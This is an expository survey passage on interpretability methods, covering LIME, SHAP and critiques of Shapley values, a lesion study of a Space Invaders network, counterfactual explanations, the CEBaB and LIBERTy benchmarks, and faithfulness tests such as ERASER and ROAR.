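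A weighted sum can't represent an OR or an AND exactly, so LIME has to compromise. Suppose we fit one to all four versions of the spam message, with a weight of 4 for the full message, 2 for each version with one word missing, and 1 for the version with neither. Leaving out the step that selects words, the score for each word is as follows:

| | Single deletion | Weighted fit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
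| OR filter | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| AND filter | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

If the weights fall more steeply, the fit moves towards the single-deletion scores. So LIME can distinguish the filters, but the size of the difference depends on how the user sets the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits and showing users the result. They also warn that the method's features cannot explain some behaviour. For example, no list of image regions can explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro".

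Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought the two lines of work together. (A 2016 forerunner, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, presents itself as an extension of Štrumbelj's method.) They noticed that LIME, Shapley sampling and several other methods all explain an output with a sum of the form

*g*(*z*) = φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + … + φ_n*z*_n,

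where *z*_i is 1 if input *i* is present and 0 if it isn't. They then asked for three properties. Local accuracy means that the sum equals the model's output when every input is present. Missingness means that an input that was absent to begin with scores 0. Consistency means that if we change the model so that an input adds at least as much as before to every group, its score doesn't go down. They proved that only the Shapley values have all three.

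LIME's weights therefore had to be wrong by this standard, and Lundberg and Lee calculated which weights would be right. A version of the input that keeps *k* of the *n* parts gets the weight

(*n* − 1) / [(*n* choose *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*)].

For four inputs, the weight is 1/4 for versions with one or three of them and 1/8 for versions with two. The weight is infinite for the full and empty versions, so the sum must match the model exactly on both. LIME gives most weight to versions close to the original, whereas these weights are as high for nearly empty versions as for nearly full ones. Fitting the sum with these weights gives the Shapley values, and Lundberg and Lee call this method Kernel SHAP. It estimates all the scores together, so it needs fewer runs of the model than sampling orders for each input separately.

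They also asked people to divide credit in two cases. In the first, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5, so single removal gives each symptom −3. The Shapley value averages that −3 with the 5 points the symptom adds on its own, which gives +1. In the second case, three men got 5, 4 and 0 answers right, and together they earned a dollar for each of the top scorer's correct answers. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. People's most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores backwards through a network.

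This is evidence that the Shapley value matches how people divide credit when told to, but not that they would choose to divide it. Someone who wanted to know how the cough affected the patient's score might well prefer −3, since the score would rise if the cough went away.

### A network that plays Space Invaders

Researchers had applied game theory to lesion experiments even earlier. Štrumbelj and Kononenko mention that Keinan and colleagues used the Shapley value in 2004 to locate functions in biological and artificial networks. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used it to find out what single lesions miss. They studied a 19-neuron network that played Space Invaders, one of the games Jonas and Kording had run on their chip. An evolutionary algorithm had designed the network's wiring. The network averaged 337 points, compared with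 1,652 for people and 148 for random moves, so it played rather badly but had clearly learned something.

Fakhar and Hilgetag first removed every neuron and every connection, one at a time. Two of the input neurons seemed to matter most. Removing neuron 0 made little difference, even though this removed all 11 of its connections, including the one from the neuron back to itself. Cutting only that self-connection crippled the network and did more damage than cutting any other single connection.

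They then estimated Shapley values by removing combinations of parts, using 1,000 random orders. Neuron 0 now ranked first, and most of its value came from the loop. The connection from input neuron −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value, although cutting it alone had no effect. They also estimated the interaction between each pair of connections, and the strongest positive interaction was between the loop and this input connection.

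Neuron 0 represented "no action". The input from neuron −4 excited it, and the loop suppressed it. Without the loop, the input excited neuron 0 so strongly that the network kept selecting "no action".

| | Input intact | Input cut |
|---|---|---|
| Loop intact | plays normally | plays normally |
| Loop cut | freezes | plays normally |

If we count normal play as 1 and freezing as 0, and leave the rest of the network alone, the Shapley value is +0.5 for the loop and −0.5 for the input, with an interaction of +1. Fakhar and Hilgetag found this pattern. The bottom row shows what neurologists call the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion undoes the damage from a first. Some theories of the effect in brains involve changes after the injury, but this network's weights were fixed, so competition between two neurons was enough to produce it.

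Fakhar and Hilgetag call the single-lesion results biased, which assumes that the Shapley value is the correct standard. The input connection's negative value gives some reason to doubt that assumption. In the intact network, the connection does no measurable harm because the loop keeps its effect in check. Its value is negative because of networks in which the loop was already missing. The combined lesions were still worthwhile because they led Fakhar and Hilgetag to a pair of connections whose relationship they could then work out, which single lesions would not have done.

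They also calculated how much each single lesion changed the correlations between neurons' activities. The lesions that changed these correlations most also tended to lower the game score most, whereas the Shapley values showed no such relationship with the changes in correlation. Because both measures came from the same single lesions, they could miss the same effects, and a researcher who took their agreement as confirmation of the single-lesion ranking might have been misled.

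The scores also didn't show that neuron 0 meant "no action" or that the loop suppressed it. To learn this, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to look at the wiring and record the neurons' activity during play. They say that a Shapley value doesn't show what computation a part performs. They treat it as a way to decide which parts to study, and that seems the right use for it. Estimating Shapley values also takes a lot of computation, which limited Fakhar and Hilgetag to 100 orders for the pairs. Their cut-off for a notable interaction was arbitrary.

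### What equal shares leave out

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) question whether the axioms suit models at all. They mainly criticize additivity, which the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein had called "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms. Adding two games together has no obvious meaning for a single model. Without additivity, other rules are possible, such as dividing the output equally among all the inputs that have any effect.

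Kumar and colleagues agree that this rule would be useless for a linear model, where the Shapley value gives sensible scores that reflect each input's coefficient. But they argue that the Shapley value can be just as uninformative for other models. One example is a model that multiplies its inputs together, where the inputs are independent and average zero. If any input is missing, the expected output is 0, so every input gets an equal share whatever its value. With inputs of 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input scores 1/3. Yet adding 1 to the smallest input would raise the output to 11, while adding 1 to the largest would raise it only to 1.1.

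Lundberg and Lee's theorem provides part of an answer, because it doesn't assume additivity. It builds on a 1985 result by Peyton Young, who replaced additivity with a condition much like consistency. The equal-division rule fails this condition because weakening one input of a linear model lowers the total, and with it every other input's share, even though the other inputs contribute exactly what they did before. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason, independent of additivity, to prefer the Shapley value.

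That reply preserves the uniqueness of the Shapley value but leaves the multiplication example unaffected. In that example, equal shares fairly describe what happens when we replace an input by its average, since replacing any of the three gives 0, but they don't show what happens when we change an input by a fixed amount. Kumar and colleagues show that the same confusion can arise with a single input. Suppose a person's score is 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with *x* = 1 gets a score of 2, and the average score is 0, so the Shapley value of *x* is +2. The person might conclude that a higher *x* would raise the score further, but any change in *x* would lower it.

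They also object that Shapley values depend on what counts as an input. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if A and B are both 1, and each is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.375. Now add a column C that is always identical to B. Under the conditional replacement rule, A rises to 0.417, while B and C get 0.167 each. The model's behaviour on real data hasn't changed, but A now appears much more important than B. If B were a protected characteristic and C an innocent-looking duplicate, two audits of the same model could report different figures for B depending on whether they included C.

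One proposed remedy is to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. A copy that comes after its original then adds nothing and gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues reply that the scores then depend on how much the user knows about causes, which they consider a serious limitation. This limitation may be unavoidable, since the data alone can't determine which of two identical columns deserves the credit.

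### Credit for an input that played no part

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical standard. Under this standard, an input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs that guarantees the output when we fix those inputs at their actual values, and irrelevant otherwise. A set is minimal if dropping any member would break the guarantee.

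One of their examples outputs *x*₂ if *x*₁ is 1, and *x*₃ if *x*₁ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. Fixing *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0 guarantees this, and no other minimal set does, so *x*₃ is irrelevant. Their formula, which treats all inputs as equally likely, nevertheless gives these Shapley values:

| | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | −1/4 | −3/8 | +1/8 |

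All of the credit for *x*₃ comes from groups that leave out *x*₁. If we don't know *x*₁, learning that *x*₃ is 1 makes an output of 1 more likely. Once we know that *x*₁ is 1, *x*₃ makes no difference.

Here the irrelevant input still has the smallest score. Huang and Marques-Silva found other functions in which an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one, or a relevant input scores 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur for Boolean functions with any number of variables. In Huang and Marques-Silva's tests, the SHAP software's rankings almost never matched those from the exact Shapley values, which is a separate problem with the approximation.

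None of this contradicts the dummy axiom, which requires a score of 0 only for an input that never affects the output, and *x*₃ does affect the output for other input values. A Shapley value combines what matters for these input values with what matters when we treat some of them as unknown. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the user wants to know. Crediting *x*₃ is misleading if the user is asking why this particular output was 0.

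Some of the critics have since narrowed their complaint. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole concept "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that some groups of inputs shouldn't count. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps Shapley's formula and attributes the errors solely to the choice of *v*. Its *v* depends on whether fixing a group of inputs is enough to determine the output, rather than on an average output. If a group that is enough is worth 1 and any other group 0, *x*₁ and *x*₂ score ½ each and *x*₃ scores 0.

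This corrects the example, but it still gives the two spam filters the same scores. Each word is sufficient for the OR filter to flag a message and only the pair is sufficient for the AND filter, so each word gets 0.5 in both. It can also be hard to decide whether a group is sufficient, because the group must guarantee the output for every possible value of the remaining inputs.

### Rankings that change with retraining

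Many people use these scores only to rank the inputs, often by averaging the size of each input's score over a dataset. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can have three properties at once when inputs are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with one another. They define the properties like this:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever that model's scores do.
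- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order, with no ties.

This sense of "faithful" doesn't require the scores themselves to match how the model reaches its output.

The theorem's one substantial premise, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property, is that for any two inputs in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. The rest of the proof is short. Suppose a lender's ranking puts income above the debt-to-income ratio. If the ranking is stable, it does so for every model. But by the premise, some model scores the debt ratio higher, and a faithful ranking for that model must put the debt ratio first. The lender's ranking therefore cannot be both stable and faithful. The researchers checked the proof by computer.

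Caraker and colleagues derive the premise for inputs that are interchangeable in the data, when the training procedure is random and has no built-in preference between them. Each input is then equally likely to rank above the other, provided that exact ties don't occur, though they concede that their argument against ties is informal. Correlation alone doesn't guarantee the premise, because if one of two correlated inputs predicts the outcome much better, every model may rank it first. The premise also fails if the training procedure always produces the same model.

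Caraker and colleagues found unstable input rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They calculate that rankings from two independently trained models will put two interchangeable inputs in opposite orders half the time. On a breast cancer dataset, the figure was 48 percent.

They don't regard this as an error in SHAP, which can calculate each model's Shapley values correctly and still rank the inputs differently for the next model. To address the problem, they give up completeness. They train at least 25 models, average the scores, and report a tie when the difference between two inputs is too small to be reliable. The averages describe what the training procedure tends to produce, which is useful to a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease. But an applicant rejected by a lender's model is asking about that model, and the others had no part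 in the decision.

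## Finding the change that would alter the output

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would have produced a different, specified output. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. The applicant may find this more useful than knowing how much each item on the form contributed to the decision. In ablation, we choose a change and measure its effect on the output, whereas here we choose the output and search for a change that produces it.

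### Why P rather than Q?

The applicant is asking why the lender rejected the application rather than approving it. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Suppose a lender rejects Bob but not Ann. Both have large debts, but only Bob has missed a payment. His debts may have helped to cause his rejection, but only the missed payment can explain why the lender rejected him rather than Ann.

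A different contrast can require a different answer. Hilton (1991) considers why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan. The war between the two countries was a necessary condition, but it doesn't explain the bombing if the questioner is comparing it with an alternative in which they were also at war. Similarly, a fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but as Lipton points out in *Making a Difference*, normally only the spark explains the fire.

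Miller (2018), in another paper called *Contrastive Explanation*, gives two reasons why people ask for explanations in this form. They tend to ask when something has surprised them, and the contrast reveals what they expected instead. A contrastive answer is also easier to give and to understand, because it can leave out everything that the two cases share. (Some philosophers reply that explaining why P happened rather than Q always involves explaining P itself.)

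Lipton also distinguished explaining an event from explaining a regularity. We explain an event by citing its cause, but to explain a regularity, such as why smoking causes cancer, we have to describe the mechanism that connects the two. A counterfactual explanation of a loan decision explains an event.

### Removing words until the label changes

Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, developed a method for explaining why a classifier had labelled a web page as adult content. Advertisers use such classifiers to keep their advertisements off these pages, and the people who run the system have to justify its decisions. Scores for thousands of separate words would be little help to them, so Martens and Provost looked for small sets of words instead. A set *E* explains why classifier *C* put document *D* in class *c* if:

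- every word in *E* appears in *D*
- *C*(*D* without *E*) ≠ *c*
- removing only some of the words in *E* leaves the class at *c*.

By this definition, the AND filter's flag has two explanations, "prize" and "winner", because deleting either word removes the flag. The OR filter's flag has only one explanation, made up of both words, because both must be deleted. Unlike Shapley values, these explanations distinguish the two filters, but they still can't show whether the OR filter counts its matches.

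Trying every combination of words would take too long for most documents, so Martens and Provost use a guided search:

1. Remove each word by itself and record the classifier's new label and score.
2. Save any word whose removal changes the label.
3. Of the combinations that haven't changed the label, take the one whose removal lowered the score most, and add each of the document's other words to it in turn.
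4. Save any enlarged combination that changes the label, and skip any that contains an explanation already found.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 30 times.

Suppose a linear classifier blocks any page that scores above 0, and one page scores 0.70. Each word adds a fixed amount to the score, say 0.40 for "adult", 0.20 for "enter", 0.15 for "age" and 0.12 for "site". Removing "adult" lowers the score to 0.30, and removing "enter" as well lowers it to 0.10. Also removing "age" lowers it to −0.05, which changes the label, so these three words are one explanation. Removing "site" instead of "age" lowers the score to −0.02, which gives a second explanation.

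No explanation of this page can be shorter than three words, because no pair adds more to the score than "adult" and "enter". Martens and Provost prove that, for linear models like this one, the first explanation the search finds is always as short as possible. This isn't guaranteed for nonlinear models. With the OR filter, removing "prize" alone doesn't change the score, so the search has no basis for trying "prize" before "every". In a long message, it might use up its 30 rounds on the wrong words.

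Martens and Provost tested the search on a collection of 25,706 web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. For a linear classifier, it found an explanation of 30 words or fewer for 84 percent of the pages they tried, in about three seconds per page. The shortest explanations averaged 15 words. For a nonlinear classifier, the search succeeded on 82 percent of pages but took nearly three minutes per page.

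The words varied greatly from page to page. A list of the words with the highest weights in the linear model would need more than 2,000 entries to explain even half of the pages. A single page also usually had many explanations. For one page, removing "searches", "nude", "domain" and "adult" changed the label. Removing "searches", "domain", "adult", "men", "lesbian" and "and" also changed it, even with "nude" left in. The word "and" is hardly evidence of adult content, but removing it as well took the score just below zero. Every word in a minimal set is necessary for that set to change the label, but some may contribute very little.

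The explanations helped find mistakes. The classifier blocked some pages that human labellers had marked as harmless, and the explanations for these decisions included words such as "warning", "explicit", "nudity" and "adults". Martens and Provost concluded that the labellers were probably wrong.

### The nearest successful application

Martens and Provost's search can also explain some decisions to let a page through. The classifier had wrongly passed 46 adult pages, and for each one the search found words whose removal would have got the page blocked, such as "watch" and "bikini" on one page. But if a page contains no evidence of adult content, removing words can't change its label. We would have to find words to add, and there are countless combinations. Covert and colleagues call removal subtractive counterfactual reasoning. A loan applicant needs to know about more than removals, because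 incomes and debts can go up as well as down.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a search that can handle numbers. They wanted to help people understand an automated decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without having to follow the system's internal logic. In their view, the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, doesn't require firms to explain that logic. They say that a counterfactual explanation describes how a decision depends on external facts.

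To train a network, we hold the examples fixed and adjust the weights until the outputs are right. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. If *x* is the actual input, *x*′ the changed one and *y*′ the output we want, they look for the *x*′ that minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the actual input. They solve this repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to *y*′. To measure distance, they suggest

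*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ_k |*x*_k − *x*′_k| / MAD_k,

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is how far input *k* typically lies from its median in the data. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, favours changing a few inputs and leaving the rest alone.

For example, a lender might score applicants by subtracting twice their debt from their income, both in thousands of pounds, and approve anyone who scores at least 25. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 10. If the MAD is 10 for income and 3 for debt, the best compromise with λ at 0.01 is to raise income to £40,000, which still leaves the score 5 short. The answer rises to £44,500 with λ at 0.1 and £44,950 with λ at 1, approaching the £45,000 needed for a score of 25.

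That answer depends on how we measure distance:

| Distance measure | Nearest change that gets the loan |
|---|---|
| Absolute differences divided by the MAD | Income rises to £45,000 |
| Absolute differences in pounds | Debt falls to £2,500 |
| Squared differences in pounds | Income rises to £33,000 and debt falls to £4,000 |

All three statements are true of the same decision, and the lender's formula gives no reason to prefer one over the others. Wachter and colleagues borrow the idea of a closest possible world from philosophers such as Lewis, who left it vague how to rank worlds by closeness. Someone running the search has to choose a ranking, and Wachter and colleagues leave that choice to the particular case.

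"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" shows how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. The data code race as 0 for white and 1 for Black. One Black student had a predicted score of −0.77, and the search looked for changes to that student's inputs that would raise the prediction to the average score of 0.

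| | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual student | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
| Squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each input's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | 0 |
| Absolute differences divided by the MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

The first search returned a grade average well above 4, the usual American maximum. It also gave the student a race of −0.3 until Wachter and colleagues restricted race to 0 or 1.

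With the last measure, the counterfactuals for both Black students in their sample changed the student's race, while those for the three white students changed only the exam score. This is good evidence that the network's predictions for the Black students depended on race, since changing an input that made no difference would only have added to the distance. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because another counterfactual for the same person might change it. A firm that reports only one counterfactual could therefore choose one that doesn't mention race.

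### When the nearest change is no help

For photographs, the nearest change is often a pattern of tiny adjustments to many pixels, which people can barely see. The altered image is an adversarial example. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that finding one is the same problem as finding a counterfactual explanation, given the right distance measure. An adversarial example reveals something about the network's behaviour, but very little about which objects in the photograph led to the label. Wachter and colleagues suggest that these images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that a changed input must be possible as well as close, and that counterfactuals won't be reliable explanations for images until researchers can describe that space better.

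Even a sensible-looking change may be impossible to make. Nobody can become younger to get a loan, and someone who changes jobs to earn more may lose a record of long employment that the lender also considers. Wachter and colleagues trained another network to predict diabetes risk, and they explained one woman's score by saying it would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. That is true if only the number in her record changes, but a treatment that changed her insulin would probably also change her blood glucose, which is another of the network's inputs.

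They defend leaving out such connections between inputs. One use of a counterfactual is to check a record for errors, and a typing error in one box doesn't alter the others. They add that an accurate model of how the inputs affect one another would be very hard to build and to explain to the public. Both points are reasonable, but the first supports using counterfactuals to contest a decision. Someone who wants a different decision next year needs to know how changing one input would affect the others.

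Their main remedy is to offer several different counterfactuals. The search starts from several random points, and the different solutions it reaches can serve as these counterfactuals. The rejected applicant could then hear about both the higher income and the lower debt, and choose the easier change. Offering more counterfactuals also makes it harder to hide a dependence on race, but they still describe only one person's decision.

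Another remedy is to restrict the search to plausible inputs. For the diabetes network, Wachter and colleagues kept every value within the range seen in the training data. *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of medical language models, argues that an explanation may have no clinical use if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive edit. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids invented inputs by comparing each case with real ones from the same dataset that differ in only a few features. However, real cases often differ from the original in several ways at once. If the nearest approved applicant has a higher income and less debt, the comparison doesn't show whether either difference alone would have been enough.

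### Rewriting restaurant reviews

Text raises a further problem because people often want to know about a concept that no single word expresses, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review, and changing it requires rewriting the review. *CEBaB*, by Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), is a collection of such rewrites for testing explanation methods. They started with 2,299 real reviews and paid people to change what each said about the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same. One simplified example changes "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" but keeps the nice decor and the rude waiter. The finished collection has 15,089 texts, each checked by five people. For 99 percent of the edits, a majority agreed that the review now said what the editor had intended.

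For a model that predicts a review's star rating, the effect of an edit is

effect = *f*(edited review) − *f*(original review),

where *f* gives a probability for each rating from one to five stars. An explanation method has to estimate this effect without seeing the edited review, and its error is the distance between its estimate and the true effect.

When the food went from bad to good, the language model BERT raised its rating by an average of 1.90 stars, and human raters raised theirs by 1.84. For service, the increases were 1.42 and 0.98. Abraham and colleagues consider the model's effects well aligned with the human ones, although BERT clearly gave more weight to service than people did.

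They compared six methods:

- CONEXP subtracts the model's average output for reviews with bad food from its average for reviews with good food.
- S-Learner fits a simple regression that predicts the model's output from the four concepts, then changes one of them.
- TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to movement along a direction in the network's activations that represents the concept.
- ConceptSHAP gives each concept a Shapley value.
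- INLP removes the information about the concept that linear classifiers can find in the activations.
- CausaLM trains a second version of the network that has lost the concept.

The baseline was much simpler. To estimate how bad food would change the model's output, it used another real review with bad food and the same service, ambiance and noise, and took the difference between the outputs for the two reviews.

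This baseline was the best method overall at estimating both the direction and the size of the effects. INLP tied with it on direction, and S-Learner was the only other method to match the best result on any measure. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the field needs better explanation methods, but the methods they compared didn't all have the same information. The baseline and S-Learner used predictions of all four concepts in each review as well as the intended change, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM used neither. INLP also used neither, so the missing information can't fully explain why the other three did badly.

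### A benchmark with known causes

Human editors can only guess how a review would have read if the food had been worse. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the editors with an explicit causal model. In its dataset of job applications, for example, an applicant's gender affects education and work experience, which affect the applicant's quality. Equations with some random noise set the value of each concept. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from those values, following a template and an invented persona.

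Each counterfactual changes one concept and keeps the noise, template and persona the same. The equations then update the concepts that depend on it, so changing the gender may also change the education, and GPT-4o writes the new text. Two other datasets cover interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work and forum posts about symptoms.

Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models. They measured each method's error and its order-faithfulness, which is how often it correctly ranks the effects of two changes. The table gives averages over all models and datasets for three of the methods.

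| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Order-faithfulness (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar real text, matched by a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Real text with the same predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactual written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

"Real" here means taken from the dataset rather than written for the explanation. The second method is essentially the *CEBaB* baseline. The first method did best, with an error of 0.16, when explaining DeBERTa, a small network trained on the same task. Its error was 0.48 when explaining GPT-4o. Much of its success may therefore come from using a matching network that resembles the model being explained.

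Counterfactuals written by language models had done better than matching on *CEBaB*. Toker and colleagues think this is because language models edit text much as people do, by changing as little as possible, which helps them on a benchmark made of human edits. That is plausible, but their own benchmark favours matching in a similar way. The matched texts come from the same invented world as the correct answers, so they already reflect how gender affects education there, while a language model rewriting a statement has to guess that effect. The minimal edit is the better test if we only want to know how a model responds to "she" in place of "he".

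*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) has a language model rewrite a text to change one concept and then check whether any other concept has changed too. This catches accidental side effects, but someone still has to decide which of them to count as part of the concept's effect.

Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly each model responded to changes in the concepts. They report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which they hadn't trained on the data, responded less to race, gender and age than the other models did, and they suggest that developers had trained the two models not to rely on such traits. GPT-4o fits this pattern in the job applications, but in the interviews with nurses it responded more strongly to race than any other model, scoring 0.72 when race's true effect in the causal model was 0.48. Some of the weaker responses could also be because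 the two models weren't trained on these datasets and so had no chance to learn the invented connections.

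## Tests of whether attributions describe the model

*CEBaB* and *LIBERTy* contain counterfactual texts that show each edit's true effect, so researchers can use them to check directly whether an explanation is right. For most models, no such texts exist, and researchers have to test a heat map indirectly, by checking for some property that a correct one should have.

### Deleting the top-scored words

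The most common test removes the parts of the input with the highest scores and measures how the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two versions of it for text. Let *x* be the text, *r* the words that an explanation selects (its rationale), and *m* the model's probability for the label it originally chose. Then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

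sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone).

A good rationale scores high on comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without those words. It scores low on sufficiency, because the model does nearly as well with those words alone. (The name is awkward, since a low sufficiency score means that the words are sufficient.)

For the message "Every winner gets a prize", the two spam filters give these results:

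| Rationale | Comprehensiveness, OR | Sufficiency, OR | Comprehensiveness, AND | Sufficiency, AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both words | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Together, the measures correctly rank the pair of words above "prize" alone for both filters. Using only one measure would leave a fault undetected, because comprehensiveness is the same for "prize" and the pair in the AND filter, and sufficiency is the same for both in the OR filter.

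Many methods score every word instead of selecting a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words and average the results. They also report results for random scores, since a figure like 0.13 is hard to interpret without a comparison. The table shows their results for film reviews. Attention weights are numbers that some networks use to combine information from different words. "Agreement" measures how well the scores pick out the passages that people marked as evidence.

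| Source of scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Gradients | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Random | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, including this one, but it had lower comprehensiveness than gradients and LIME on all seven. LIME scored best on both deletion measures on six of the seven.

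### Grading ablation by more ablation

LIME may succeed partly because it fits its scores to the model's outputs on texts with words deleted, and the two measures also delete words. To take an extreme case, suppose a test deletes only the top-scored word, and one of the competing methods scores each word by the effect of deleting it alone. That method can't lose, whatever the model, because its score is exactly what the test measures. If the test deletes more words, the method can lose because words interact, but it still has an advantage.

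The replacement rule can favour a method too. Integrated gradients usually start from a black image, so a test that blacks out pixels uses the same definition of absence. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues consider this match desirable in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), because a score has meaning only relative to its baseline and a test with another replacement could be biased. Their argument is reasonable if the score is meant only as an edit claim. If it is meant as a reliance claim, though, the method and the test can both be wrong in the same way. In the brain scan example, blacking out healthy tissue changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy". An occlusion map would highlight that tissue, and a deletion test with black patches would confirm the map.

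### Retraining after removal

Deletion tests also rely on off-distribution inputs. To deal with this, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker who wrote with Mentch.) It works as follows:

1. Use the attribution method to score every pixel in the training and test images.
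2. Replace a fixed share of each image's pixels, starting with the highest-scored, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Lower accuracy is supposed to indicate a better attribution method. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting on three collections of photographs. They compared the methods with random scores and with an edge filter, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network.

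The original network correctly labelled 76.68 percent of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5 percent, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed to label the photographs had therefore survived, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

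Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did worse than random scores at every level of removal on all three collections. They did no better than the edge filter. Averaging the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, a method called SmoothGrad, didn't help. But squaring those maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than random scores.

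ROAR can misjudge an attribution because the retrained network is a different model. For the filter that checks only for "prize", the correct attribution gives all the credit to that word. In 900 of the 1,000 messages, "prize" and "winner" are either both present or both absent. If we delete "prize" everywhere and retrain, the new filter can use "winner" and still be right 90 percent of the time. If the words always appeared together, accuracy wouldn't fall at all, and ROAR would wrongly score the correct attribution as uninformative.

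Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model and that inputs can be redundant. They test several levels of removal, hoping to see accuracy fall sharply when the last redundant input is removed. They also argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. That is reasonable for a well-trained model, but it isn't guaranteed. For example, the original filter might have learned to check only for "winner", although "prize" was the correct rule. Deleting "winner" and retraining would raise accuracy from 90 to 100 percent, while deleting "prize", which the original filter ignores, would leave it at 90. ROAR would therefore score an attribution to "prize" above the correct attribution to "winner".

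ROAR is therefore better evidence about where the data contain information than about which information a particular network uses. It also shows that accuracy in an ordinary deletion test, which does not retrain the model, can fall even when the removed inputs are useless. Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 4 useful inputs out of 16 and removed the useless inputs first. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking of the inputs looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until only the useful inputs were left.

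### Keeping the top-scored pixels

Cai and colleagues think that well-known methods do poorly on ROAR largely because of negative attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so the pixels with the most negative attributions stay in the picture, and these can contain a lot of information about the object. Suppose a wing shape raises a network's raw score for "kite" by 1 and its raw score for "eagle" by 3. The network converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so if both labels started at 0.50, the probability of "kite" falls to 0.12. The wing gets a negative attribution for "kite" even though it is evidence of a kite. ROAR leaves it in, and the retrained network can learn to recognise kites from it.

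A result from Hooker and colleagues fits this diagnosis. Squaring the basic methods' scores, which removes the signs, moved those methods from below random to slightly above it. But SmoothGrad's squared version gained much more than squaring alone accounted for, so signs are probably only part of the explanation.

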